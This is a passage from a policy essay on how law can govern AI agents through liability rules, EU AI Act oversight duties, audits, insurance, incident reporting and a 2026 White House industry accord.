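The directive leaves out many harms that AI agents are likely to cause in offices. It covers damage to people but not to businesses, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and its preamble excludes purely financial losses. It would not have helped Moffatt, whose only loss was that he paid too much for a flight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that the AI Liability Directive, which the EU withdrew, would have made evidence about AI easier to handle in other lawsuits and has no successor.

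Liability's main weakness is that many victims never sue. In theory, courts could correct for this by raising damages. Under Shavell's formula, damages equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If only one misled passenger in 50 claimed, Air Canada would have to pay Moffatt about C$32,500 instead of C$650.88. But courts would struggle to estimate that chance, and higher damages have no effect on a company that can't pay them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals that would instead make developers and deployers prove that their systems weren't at fault, which would encourage more victims to sue.

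The type of liability also affects how much companies use AI. Under a negligence rule, a careful company has no reason to limit how often it runs a risky system, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. A court might well find that the telephone company was right not to review its better agent's work, and the customers would then bear the whole $250,000 loss. Strict liability would make the company count that loss when it decides how much work to give the agent.

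### Requiring human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

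Neither article requires human-in-the-loop control. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person in every decision. It argues that a well-designed monitoring system, in which a person can step in but doesn't have to approve everything, may protect people better. The rule therefore leaves room for the cheaper controls that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Reacting to problems may not be enough for AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers would then have to design them so that people can also anticipate problems.

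An oversight duty makes a company pay for supervision even if others bear the harm. The telephone company that bears only a quarter of the harm would have to keep the clerk who checks for errors. But the duty gives the company no reason to care how many errors she catches, so the company will tend to look for the cheapest reviewer the law accepts.

A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a company's human fallback is real. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system could demand compensation if its staff can't override it. A patient has no contract with the developer and can't make that demand.

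### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they depended on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes reliably, which the evidence suggests people can't do. He also argues that the rules give a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a faulty system because a person is nominally in charge, and the agency and the supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

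The experiments with radiologists and with Claude Code's testers support the first part of his argument. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) also warns that people tend to oversee algorithms poorly, and adds that they cannot review a system without enough information about it. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to prove, because nobody knows how many agencies would have rejected the software if they couldn't have promised human review. Green studied governments, whose incentives differ from those of businesses. Among businesses, his argument seems to apply best to health insurers.

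A rule can address much of this criticism by requiring evidence that the oversight works. Green himself wants agencies to provide such evidence and submit it to public review before they adopt an algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) suggests checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, how long they spend and whether they have the authority to refuse. It warns that a high correction rate can mean reviewers are overruling correct decisions.

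*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks for human oversight under Article 14, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. A system could pass that check even if its operator never noticed a reason to intervene, so the choice of test matters.

A better test would slip known errors into the reviewer's normal work. If she caught all 15, the rule of thumb for rare events implies that she probably misses no more than a fifth of errors. An insurance regulator could test doctors the same way, using patient records in which the software's forecast was deliberately wrong, and those who spent 1.2 seconds on each case would fail.

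Regulators would still have to decide how many errors a reviewer may miss. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that no agreed measure of "safe enough" exists, and that the answer depends on the system, the reviewer and the setting. Reviewers might also pay more attention if they knew a test was under way. But even a lenient pass mark would expose the worst rubber-stamping, and regulators could bar companies from using a system whose reviewers failed.

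### Audits, insurance and incident reports

Independent audits can help buyers who can't judge an AI system themselves. If buyers trust the audit, a careful seller can charge more. Two California bills introduced in 2025 were meant to organise the market for audits. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

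Auditors may be too lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them, as steamboat inspectors were under the 1838 law. A legal defence for certified developers would make lenient audits a more serious problem, because developers would be liable for less of the harm. The defence is reasonable if certification reliably shows that a system is safe. Otherwise, the public loses the protection of liability and gets little in return.

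Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of a disaster in advance. The firm with $20 million in assets had no reason to buy a $30,000 monitoring system against a $1 billion disaster. If the law required full insurance, a premium that just covered the expected damage would be $100,000 a year without the system and $20,000 with it. The firm would then buy the system and save $50,000 overall, provided the insurer could check that the system was in use.

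Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. An insurer can inspect its customers, make them pay part of each loss, charge careful ones less and refuse careless ones. But insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

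Trout expects insurance to do little about small accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes firms for those. He sees more potential in insuring against catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He recommends that policymakers require a few major AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialised mutual insurer that the developers own together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for one member's disaster. He would bar developers from using their own insurance subsidiaries, because that would leave the risk inside the company. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would do less good. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research.

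The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion can make a wealthy company more careful, because the company would have to pay for its own accidents. If the company is small, the exclusion mostly means that victims would get less compensation. If no insurer will sell AI cover, a law requiring companies to have it would in effect ban them from deploying AI.

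Incident reports give regulators some of the information that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, and help victims find out what happened. The federal crash-reporting order requires them for self-driving cars. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't cover an ordinary company whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier or denies a valid claim.

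The main objection to incident reporting is that it can punish honest companies, because those that look hard for failures report more of them. Regulators can reduce this problem by fining companies for hiding incidents instead of for having them. They should also ask how many actions the agents took, since 50 errors in a million payments is a far better record than 10 in a thousand.

### The case for waiting

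Rules made early can cost more than the harm they prevent, and they can favour large companies over small ones. Suppose an annual audit costs $500,000. A company whose agents take 10 million actions a year pays five cents per action, while a rival whose agents take 100,000 pays $5. The smaller company may have to leave the market even if its agents are safer.

Rules can also delay technology that is safer than what it replaces. By Waymo's figures, a rule that required humans to drive 10 million of its miles would have led to about 31 more injury crashes. Targeted restrictions, such as California's freeway ban, limit this harm.

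In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say there are credible concerns that existing rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy." But they also say governments can and must regulate new uses of AI that have serious consequences.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers has no effect if it is below the level they would choose anyway. A higher standard makes them spend more on safety training, and the developer spends at least as much as before. But these costs reduce profits, so a very strict standard could lead deployers to stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market. A moderate minimum for the developer is more promising. The developer would otherwise spend too little, so the minimum raises the industry's total profit as long as deployers still pay for some training themselves. Tsoy notes that Laufer and colleagues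 found in another model that weak safety rules could backfire, but doesn't find this effect in a model with competing deployers.

Deterring companies from using AI can benefit society, however. Suppose the telephone company's agent saves $4 per change but causes an average of $10 of harm, of which the company bears a quarter. Without review, the company gains $1.50 per change while society loses $6. If the law requires a $4 review that catches 80% of errors, the company would lose 50 cents per change, so it stops using the agent. Society is better off if the clerks who take over make few mistakes. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, so this outcome can be a loss by that measure.

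Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator can achieve, and leaves out catastrophic risk. The result is therefore a good argument against strict minimums for everyday tools, where mistakes are small and deployers bear the losses. It is much less relevant to rules for a developer whose worst accident could cost more than it owns. Waiting to regulate such a developer is also riskier, because its first accident may be catastrophic.

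### The White House accord

The US government has chosen to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

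Under the accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that those controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have its board review the results. These are sensible forms of human control, and the accord costs a small company nothing because it binds only the companies that signed. But it does little to change the signatories' incentives. A company that breaks its promise faces no fine and owes victims no more than it otherwise would. It might still lose some trust, and the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

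The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced the following dates, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't access |
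| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This is more progress than many voluntary agreements make in two months. But the companies write their own minimum standards and choose their own auditors, and none of the announced deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings. Without publication, buyers and courts learn nothing new. The companies could also change their minds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development.

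The accord covers only one of the four systems compared using Shavell's tests, the developer of the most capable models. It places no requirements on an insurer that uses software to deny care. Shavell's tests favour regulating developers of the most capable models because they couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and the accord doesn't address that problem.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. The companies' deadlines will have passed by then, so the task force could ask whether any auditor had made a company delay or change a model.
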